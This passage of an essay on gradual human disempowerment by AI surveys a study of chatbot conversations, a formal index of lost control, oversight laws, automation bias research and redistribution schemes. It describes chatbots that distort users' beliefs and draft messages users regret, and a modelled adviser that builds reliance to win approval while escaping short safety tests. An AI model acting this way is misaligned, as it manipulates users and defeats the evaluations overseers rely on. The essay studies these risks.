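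3. It also rated four things that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability.
4. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading users' chats.

More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe would still count as agreement.

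Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

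About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users mostly asked for this sort of help themselves, such as whether they were in the wrong or what to text a partner, and then accepted the answer with little resistance.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and sometimes acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had taken actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The real rates are probably higher, since many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

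The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. They also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people discussed can't explain all of the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about, which would make the remaining rated conversations look riskier. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, so the releases alone probably don't explain it.

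Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Their approval fell below average when they seemed to have acted against their values or relied on a judgment that wasn't their own. It stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect these problems, particularly the errors people are least likely to notice.

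User approval could also be a poor guide for training. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often the answers were disempowering.

None of this shows whether institutions need people less. The study covers one company's consumer chatbot and treats each conversation separately. A claims clerk who loses her job to AI would not count as situationally disempowered if she understands what has happened and responds according to her values. A man whom Claude misleads about his girlfriend could count, even though he has lost no influence over the government. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the situational kind, and leave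 structural forms to future work.

Before AI agents replace people outright, people may have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want. This is plausible, but testing it would require data on what the teams produce and whom they displace.

### A formal index of lost control

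*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) also uses the example of navigation but treats it differently. A driver asks an AI system for directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't work out the route alone. She still gets where she wants to go, but Oberman counts her habit of never overruling the AI as a loss because she could no longer protect herself if the advice turned bad.

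Oberman's index is what a person could have secured without an AI adviser, minus what they obtain with it:

Dₜ = V₀ − E[Vₜ]

V₀ is the value of what the person could have achieved alone when they first started using the adviser. E[Vₜ] is the expected value of what they obtain with the adviser from time t onwards. Both measure value by the person's original goals. The score is positive if the person is worse off than they would have been alone, and negative if the adviser has helped.

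The same index can be split into three parts:

Dₜ = S + G − B

S is the damage past advice has already done, for example by persuading someone to sell their house. G is how much less the person could now be sure of getting if the advice were as bad as possible. B is how much better the actual advice is than that worst case.

In Oberman's example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task that they value at 1 and an easy one that they value at 0. Alone, they always choose the hard task. A bad adviser steers them towards the easy one and also sends messages that build reliance. Let r be the share of choices in which the person follows the advice. If each such message closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance, then

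rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + 0.1(1 − rₜ)

The table gives the results for each choice. The kind adviser has the same influence but always recommends the hard task.

| | Reliance | Value the person can guarantee | Index with a bad adviser | Index with a kind adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **After one message** | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **After two messages** | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 |

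With the kind adviser, the index stays at zero because the adviser's help exactly offsets the drop in what the person can guarantee. But if the adviser changes, the person can guarantee only 0.81. Anyone using the index to detect disempowerment should therefore report the guarantee separately. Otherwise, a person who relies on the adviser staying kind will get the same score as someone who doesn't.

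Oberman's model also shows how a safety test could miss the problem. Suppose an adviser earns approval for its answers, and users who rely on it more approve more. Building reliance then loses the adviser some approval now but gains it more later. With one set of numbers, the adviser's best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, so a tester who tried only short sessions would find nothing wrong.

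The index leaves out the skills people lose through disuse and any change in what they want. It also covers only one person and one adviser, so it wouldn't detect that a person's employer or government needed them less. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and combines it across people and over time. But it doesn't examine people's ability to influence one another's power, which is much of politics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a score for human agency from 0 to 1 but doesn't specify how influence is distributed. If the score were an average, it could stay the same while a few thousand people gained all the influence that everyone else lost.

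## Can people keep their influence by staying in jobs and decisions?

Institutions might stop serving people once they no longer need them, so one response is to keep institutions dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues list several ways a government could do this by law. It could require a person to approve important decisions, reserve some roles for people, bar AI systems from owning property, or subsidize human work.

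Requiring human approval for decisions gives a person the power to refuse. Requiring employers to fill a role with a person makes them depend on that person. A ban on AI ownership keeps profits with people, and a subsidy for human labor keeps people employed when AI would be cheaper. Legislators have written all four measures into laws or bills, though mostly for reasons other than preserving human influence, such as making products safe or preventing unfair dismissal.

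### Human approval

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known law on human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. The consolidated text (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires developers to build these systems so that overseers can interpret their output, override it and stop the system safely. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

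This is weaker than a right to human approval, because a person must be able to step in but doesn't have to review each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule. The Act doesn't apply to military systems.

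Article 14 also doesn't apply to these systems yet. It was due to apply to many of them from 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to the European standards bodies twice missing their deadline for the technical standards that developers need.

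California has gone further on discipline and firing. On 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing an earlier version, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate its output, and the worker can ask which data the employer used. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other American state had such a ban. The law gives a claims clerk some protection if software wrongly rates her as lazy, but it doesn't stop her employer from deciding that it no longer needs claims clerks. A companion law, SB 951, requires employers to give workers more information about layoffs that AI causes, but still allows the layoffs.

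### Does the person approving have real control?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the software governments use. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that oversight rules can make matters worse by making faulty software look safe and letting agencies and suppliers blame the people assigned to check it.

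In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, students monitored a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. Both groups had accurate instruments. Students with the aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to report, while those without it missed 3% of the same problems.

Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

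| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 80% | 20% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81% | 25% |
| **Very experienced** | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the experts misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. Training may not solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received ChatGPT advice with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

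Not every study finds that people defer more to machines than to other people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because an official who defers equally to software and to a respected colleague may still approve whatever the software recommends.

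Human checks are harder to defend when the AI is better at the task than the person checking it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So as AI improves, employers will increasingly be able to argue that requiring human approval makes their decisions less accurate.

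These studies measure accuracy rather than influence. Someone who approves thousands of routine claims without much thought might still refuse an order to cut off a whole city. Human approval is probably a poor way to catch small errors, but it works better against rare, outrageous orders if the person can recognise one and won't lose their job for refusing it. It is therefore more valuable in an army than in a claims office.

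### Ten thousand decisions a day

Reviewers also need time. Suppose an insurer's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 833 hours, enough to occupy 104 people for eight hours without a break. If the insurer hires ten reviewers instead, each decision gets less than 30 seconds. In both cases, the insurer can truthfully tell customers that a person approved every decision.

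Real reviews can be much shorter than that. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, after software flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one person could get through the example's 10,000 decisions in under three and a half hours. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

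Courts can refuse to count token review by a person as human involvement. European data protection law limits decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. California's courts may similarly have to decide what it means to "corroborate" a dismissal.

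The ten reviewers could be more useful if they checked a random sample of decisions instead of trying to read everything. At five minutes per decision, they could properly review 960 a day. If the AI gets 2% of its decisions wrong, it makes 200 mistakes a day, and the sample would contain about 19 of them. If the reviewers caught most of those 19, the insurer would have a fair idea of how often its AI goes wrong and why. Customers affected by the other 181 mistakes would still need a way to appeal to a person.

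Green also recommends moving responsibility for oversight from individuals to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. An agency that proposed ten reviewers for 10,000 decisions would at least have to defend that number. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan. One expert says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

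### A conference that asks for explanations

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to ensure that people understand the work they sign, which a signature alone can't show. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each paper needs a video of one of its authors explaining the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and named. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

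The rules are meant to ensure that at least one person can explain each result, not that people do all the work. A planning office could do the same by having an official explain a sample of decisions aloud, without notes, before the council adopts them.

It is too early to know whether the STOC rules work. An author could read out a script that AI wrote. The rules also haven't kept the workload down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes a related proposal from a group of professors. They want hiring committees to consider any works a candidate produced before July 2026 but at most three produced since, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Understanding may be harder to fake in that test, because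 the committee can ask follow-up questions.

STOC can insist on this because researchers want its approval, and a paper that nobody understands is worth less to other researchers. But an insurer's customers mostly want their claims paid, so they have little reason to prefer a company whose managers can explain its software.

### Jobs that only people may do

A ban on AI in certain roles protects people more directly than an approval rule does. A school that must have human teachers has to recruit them, train them and listen to them when they threaten to strike.

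*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes several state laws from September 2026 that keep people in certain jobs and decisions. Administrators can't replace California State University's academic staff with AI, and employees and contractors in public schools must be human. Licensed health workers must make the decisions in clinical settings. Lawyers may not hand core legal work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Merchant cautions that some of the laws are narrow and that legislators scaled others down to pass them.

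A law can keep a person in a job even as AI takes over the work. A teacher might spend the day reading out lessons that AI has written and entering grades that AI has chosen. Oklahoma tried to prevent this with a law its governor signed in May 2026. Teachers must review anything AI produces before using it in class, and schools may not use AI as the primary basis for grading or for deciding whether a pupil moves up a year, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) explains. Other limits on AI's role restrict only how it is presented. A Tennessee law in force since July 2026 bars developers from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional (LexBlog, 2026), but people can still use a chatbot as a therapist.

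Even a strict ban may protect a job that brings little influence. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, which has kept attendants in work but hasn't given them much say over the oil industry. A government would protect human influence better by keeping people as soldiers, police officers, judges and senior officials, who can stop something by refusing to cooperate. But the laws in California and Oklahoma mostly protect teachers, health workers and lawyers, who had unions or professional bodies to speak for them.

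### No property and no legal personhood

A company can own land and sue people because the law treats it as a legal person. If AI systems had the same status, they could keep what they earned, which Tom Davidson identified as one way people might lose control of the economy. Several American states have moved to deny AI systems that status.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
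| **Idaho, North Dakota, Utah** | Deny AI legal personhood | Enacted in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| **Tennessee** | Excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the legal meaning of "person" | Enacted in April 2026 |
| **Oklahoma** | Would have declared that AI systems aren't persons and can't hold legal rights | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, then died in the Senate |
| **Ohio** | Would also bar AI from owning property or running companies | In a House committee, at last report in March 2026 |
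| **Missouri, South Carolina, Washington** | Would deny AI legal personhood | Pending in June 2026 |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) is the source for the earlier laws and the pending bills. Tennessee's bill became law on 28 April, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Its sponsors had mentioned robots serving as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

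The most detailed bill is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, under which an AI system could not own land, bank accounts, patents or digital assets. Anything the system produced would belong to the person responsible for it, who would also be liable for any harm it caused. Calling a system "aligned" would not by itself reduce that liability. Any appointment of an AI system as a company's officer, director or manager would be legally void. The committee held hearings in late 2025, but the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current legislature's term ends this month.

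Such laws would make it harder for AI systems to build up wealth in their own name, but would do less to stop them from controlling wealth held in someone else's name. Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are registered, already requires company directors to be natural persons, but a board of people can still approve everything an AI system recommends. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write rules that bind it to follow an AI system's decisions, and leave it with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. Ohio's ban on AI managers might block the arrangement there, but the founder could register the company in another state.

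Writing in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost objects that these laws have no expiry date and no procedure for considering new evidence. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that some AI systems will have inner experience within a decade. He suggests that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

Rost has a good argument against bills like Ohio's, which declares that AI systems aren't conscious. A legislature can't make that true by voting for it. But a ban on ownership doesn't need the declaration, because a government could have good reason to keep property in human hands even if some AI systems were conscious. An expiry date is also risky, because in ten years legislators may depend more on AI, and on companies that would profit from ending the ban, than they do now.

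### Paying for human work

Subsidies leave employers free to use AI but make people cheaper to keep. California's Community NEWS Act, which Newsom signed, offers news organisations a tax credit for each journalist they employ. The credits begin in 2027 and are refundable (Ward, 2026, *Governor Signs Ward’s Community NEWS Act*), so a newsroom that owes little tax still gets the money. According to Merchant, they are worth $20,000 a year for each of the first five full-time reporters, $15,000 for each additional one, and $7,500 for part-time journalists.

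Suppose a reporter costs a newspaper $80,000 a year and an AI service that could replace most of her work costs $10,000. Dismissing her would save the newspaper $70,000 without the credit and $50,000 with it. The credit may be enough to save her job if readers value her reporting, because the newspaper would also lose subscribers by dismissing her. But if AI could do the work equally well for almost nothing, the credit would have to cover nearly her whole salary.

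Supporters expect the credits to be worth more than $200 million over five years (Peck 2026, *California invests in local news*). At $15,000 to $20,000 each, that would support roughly 2,000 to 2,700 full-time reporters a year. Newsom has asked for changes so that the money doesn't subsidise hedge funds that own newspapers. Similar credits for every occupation that AI could take over would cost far more, which is one reason people propose taxing AI to pay for them.

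A subsidised job gives a worker less influence than a job the employer needs done. If an employer keeps someone only for the tax credit, the employer loses only the credit when that person strikes. The worker now depends on the legislature that pays for the credit, which is especially awkward for journalists, who report on legislators. Local reporting may still be one of the better things to subsidise, since it helps other people notice what their institutions are doing.

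### Do those who hold back fall behind?

All four measures are a burden, so firms and countries that adopt them may lose ground to rivals that don't. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition limits how freely societies can choose their technology. A society can reject a useful technology, but it then risks being dominated by a society that adopted it.

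MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe applied this to governments in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). They argue that competition between states favours the internal arrangements that make a state strong, and that technology changes which arrangements do so. On this view, automation could favour states that depend less on their citizens.

Japan's history supports both sides. Its rulers kept out most foreigners and restricted guns for more than two centuries, which shows that a society can hold back for a long time when nobody is pressing it. But after American warships arrived in 1853, Japan soon had to open its ports.

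But those who hold back don't always fall behind. In 1847, Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours of work a day. The industry kept growing, and Britain remained the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth into the twentieth century. Ten years before the law, the economist Nassau Senior had claimed that a shorter day would ruin British cotton mills because they made all their profit in the last hour. The law applied to every British mill, so none could undercut the others by ignoring it, and Britain was far enough ahead of other countries to bear the cost.

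Human review can also be inexpensive. If each of the 104 reviewers cost the insurer $60,000 a year, full review would add about $2.50 to each decision, assuming 250 working days. A state that required this of every insurer wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage, and customers might hardly notice the added cost. A trading firm that makes thousands of decisions a second couldn't have people review them all, however much it spent. Limits are therefore most likely to last in local services such as insurance, schools and hospitals, and least likely in finance, software and war.

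Davidson argues that the leaders in AI are few enough to agree on limits. This argument is stronger if governments can regulate the firms within their borders, because a government that wants to solve the problem of competition between firms can then do so with an ordinary law.

Governments don't always want to regulate AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from doing so. It set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome" and threatened to withhold some federal grants. Many states went ahead with regulation anyway, and by June 2026 the White House had given no sign of having sued a state or withheld money, according to High Plains Public Radio. But in Oklahoma, a bill requiring human oversight of AI in state agencies died in the Senate, along with a bill on AI personhood.

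Timing matters too, because unions' political leverage depends on having members with jobs. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that California's unions, which have millions of working members, won seven of the nine AI bills they wanted after warning Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He vetoed the other two, which concerned health care, and also vetoed a separate bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before introducing AI that affected their members.

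### Limits that rivals share

Rival countries would have to agree to limit themselves. The United States and China have made a start, but it is unclear what they have agreed to. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, reported by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that this didn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower but clearer commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed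 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put that commitment in writing.

Even a written promise would be hard to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors enforced a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. They told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nothing comparable exists for AI. An inspector could see an officer at a console, but not whether the officer ever refuses a recommendation, or whether a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. The paper suggests governments might begin with confidence-building measures, which rely on openness about what each side is doing and don't require agreed limits.

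Limits on the most capable AI would slow everything that depends on it. In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. But it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). To enforce a limit on capabilities, a government would need to watch a handful of AI companies, rather than every employer in the country as a rule about jobs would require. But if China didn't adopt a similar limit, American companies would argue that they were losing the race, and Congress would come under pressure to relax the American one.

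Kulveit and colleagues themselves regard such limits as mostly stopgaps. The better AI gets, the more an institution loses by keeping people in charge, so a rule that costs $2.50 a decision today could cost far more once AI can do things that no reviewer could follow. A stopgap can still keep trained people in place while a society works out something more durable. That would be most useful in armies and police forces, where a loss of human control would be hardest to reverse. Yet the EU's law leaves out armies and allows exemptions for the police, and neither government has written down the only recent US–Chinese agreement on military decisions.

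## Can taxes and shared ownership replace wages?

If an insurance office no longer needs its clerks, a government could pay them directly instead of trying to save their jobs. It could tax AI to raise the money, or own part of the AI companies and share out the profits. Either approach might leave a former clerk with more money than she used to earn, but it wouldn't necessarily give her any say over the companies and the government that paid her.

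### Taxing AI

Governments generally tax wages more heavily than capital, so they lose revenue when income shifts from workers to the owners of machines. Anthropic (2026) makes this point in its Economic Policy Framework and lists possible replacements, including higher taxes on capital gains, taxes on spending, and levies on AI use. The levies could apply to a company's revenue, its computing power or its tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic is considering these options for a future in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and isn't ready to advocate any of them. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital and "taxes related to automated labor" (Fortune, 2026).

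One American bill would tax AI tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, to provide jobs if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

AI may be so cheap that taxing its use would raise little money. If an insurance office replaced clerks earning a total of $10 million with $200,000 of AI, as in the earlier example, even a 50% tax on the AI would raise only $100,000, or 1% of the lost wages. Most of the savings would go to the insurer's shareholders or customers. To tax those savings, a government would have to tax profits or spending, and a tax on spending would miss whatever the companies reinvested.

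None of these taxes gives citizens influence. They might even reduce it, by making the government depend on a few large taxpayers.

### Basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that it could become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He suggested paying for it by taxing AI companies or capital gains.

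Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 265 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output. If AI doubled output, the same payments would cost a twentieth. So a rich country could probably afford a modest basic income if it managed to tax the growth.

The best recent American evidence on how people use such money comes from a trial that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund. From late 2020, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, without conditions. It gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month, and assigned people to the groups at random. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that the larger payment reduced labour-market participation by about 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a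 week. Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more to other people. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement didn't last. David Broockman and colleagues found little change in recipients' political views or participation.

The trial suggests that most people who get $1,000 a month keep working. It can't show how they would live if there were no work to go back to. The recipients also had a firm promise of three years of payments, and the funders had no reason to break that promise.

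### Owning half of every AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a more ambitious scheme, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of the company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who proposed the idea, value these stakes at about $7 trillion in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They point out that the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells in 1929, so a tax needn't be in cash. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might still challenge the law as unconstitutional.

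Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person, which is less than a typical full-time American worker earns in a week. To pay every adult $1,000 a month at the same 5% rate, the fund would need to be about nine times as large. Even $350 billion a year might be hard to raise. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms don't yet make a profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

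The bill would do more for public influence than for incomes. The fund would receive half of every class of share, including any that carry extra votes, and as many board seats as those shares could win. Its directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. With half the votes, the fund could block most shareholder resolutions but would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass them.

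But seven commissioners would cast those votes, not citizens, and the president would appoint them from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress. A voter who disliked a company's plans would have to help elect politicians who might eventually choose different commissioners. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst quoted by Thomson Reuters, also objects that a government can't regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them.

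Altman has suggested taking shares more slowly. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes his idea of an annual tax on large companies of 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay it and the fund never sold any, then after n years the fund would own

1 − 0.975ⁿ

of each company. That comes to 22% after ten years and half after about 27. OpenAI's formal proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" would pay returns to citizens but leaves open how to finance the fund, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as early and exploratory.

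By July 2026, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the administration would probably need Congress's permission to hold the shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz fear that a voluntary deal would bring the public non-voting shares, which a later administration could give back, and that the companies would expect lighter regulation in return.

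### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. It invests part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund, and for more than three decades a formula based on the fund's earnings set the payment. Then oil prices fell and the state ran a large budget deficit. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so residents received $1,022 each. A state senator sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the dividend every year, like other spending.

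Alaska's dividend now competes with schools and roads for state money. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's bill lists these figures as a precedent, but the payments it proposes for Americans could be cut in the same way, because Congress would have to approve the money each year and could approve none.

Alaska's fund has lasted better than its dividend. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution prevents politicians from spending the principal, but no similar provision protects the payments to residents.

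Alaskans lost this money even though they could vote and the state still needed their work. But for most of them the dividend was extra income, and many wanted the public services that the same money could fund. People who lived entirely on a dividend would suffer much more from a cut and would presumably fight much harder to stop it.

Norway's fund supports the government's budget rather than paying dividends to individuals, and ministers aim to spend no more than about 3% of its value a year. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and votes them, but small stakes give it little control. In November 2025 it opposed a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but Tesla's other shareholders easily approved the package.

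That same month, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's rules for divesting from companies on ethical grounds. The government had feared that the rules would force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies. Owning shares in a company can therefore make the public less willing to restrain it, because the public loses money when the company does.

### Shares and computing for each person

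A government could also give assets to people directly. The United States has begun to do this with investment accounts for children, and puts $1,000 into the account of each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would extend such accounts to all working-age adults and fund them partly with shares in AI companies.

At 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. Withdrawing 4% a year to get $20,000 would require a balance of $500,000. Anthropic accepts that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for jobs lost soon, so it wants to start them before unemployment rises.

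People may also sell what they receive. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a few businessmen later gained control of the most valuable companies, partly through insider deals. The United States avoided this problem in 1971, when it gave Alaska Natives shares in new regional corporations. The shareholders elect the boards and generally can't sell their shares. Similar rules could keep AI shares widely spread, though owners couldn't use them to raise cash for an urgent bill.

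In 2024, Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of a future AI model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. The income from selling a slice would depend on the price of computing, so a recipient might get very little if AI became cheap. But she could use her slice to run a business or challenge a benefits decision without paying for the computing. She would lose this influence if the data centre's operator stopped serving her.

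### Paid but not needed

These schemes can all shift responsibility for people's incomes from employers to the state. An employer who needs a clerk loses something if she leaves, and the clerk can look for another job if she is treated badly. A former clerk who lives on public payments depends on the goodwill of the state, which is her only payer and saves money by paying her less. She can't strike, and she can't easily earn a living elsewhere.

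Governments have sometimes attached political conditions to benefits. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant to the United States, paid into Social Security for about 19 years and retired in 1955. The next year the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and stopped his pension. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension by five votes to four, ruling that workers have no property right to future benefits.

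Recipients might also compete with one another. In his interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud compared people on a basic income to baby birds cheeping for food. If the total is fixed, more for one person means less for the rest, so people have a reason to argue that others' ways of life deserve less support. He accepted that they might instead campaign together for a larger total. Equal payments would leave less to argue about, although a disabled person may need more than her neighbour.

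How much people could do about a cut would depend on the scheme.

| Scheme | Who could stop the income? | What could recipients do? |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic income** | The legislature | Vote or protest, or sue if the constitution guarantees the payment |
| **Sanders's public fund** | Congress, or companies that pay no dividends | Elect politicians who would choose different commissioners |
| **Shares in each person's name** | Company boards, or a government that seizes the shares | Vote the shares, or sue |
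| **Computing for each person** | The data centre's operator, or the government | Switch to another operator, if there is one |

Defenders of redistribution can fairly reply that wages and property already depend on the state, so earning a wage doesn't make people independent of it. Courts enforce employment contracts, and governments can cut people off from their savings. In February 2022, Canada had banks freeze the accounts of some people involved in the truckers' protests. But workers have two protections that a population without work would lack. They can earn more if their savings disappear, and a government that robbed them would soon collect less tax.

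Constitutional protection is a more promising answer. It has preserved the principal of Alaska's fund through several budget crises, and a Canadian court ruled in 2024 that freezing the protesters' accounts had violated their rights. Such protection works only while the government obeys the courts, but a payment guaranteed by the constitution would be harder to cut than one that politicians approve every year.

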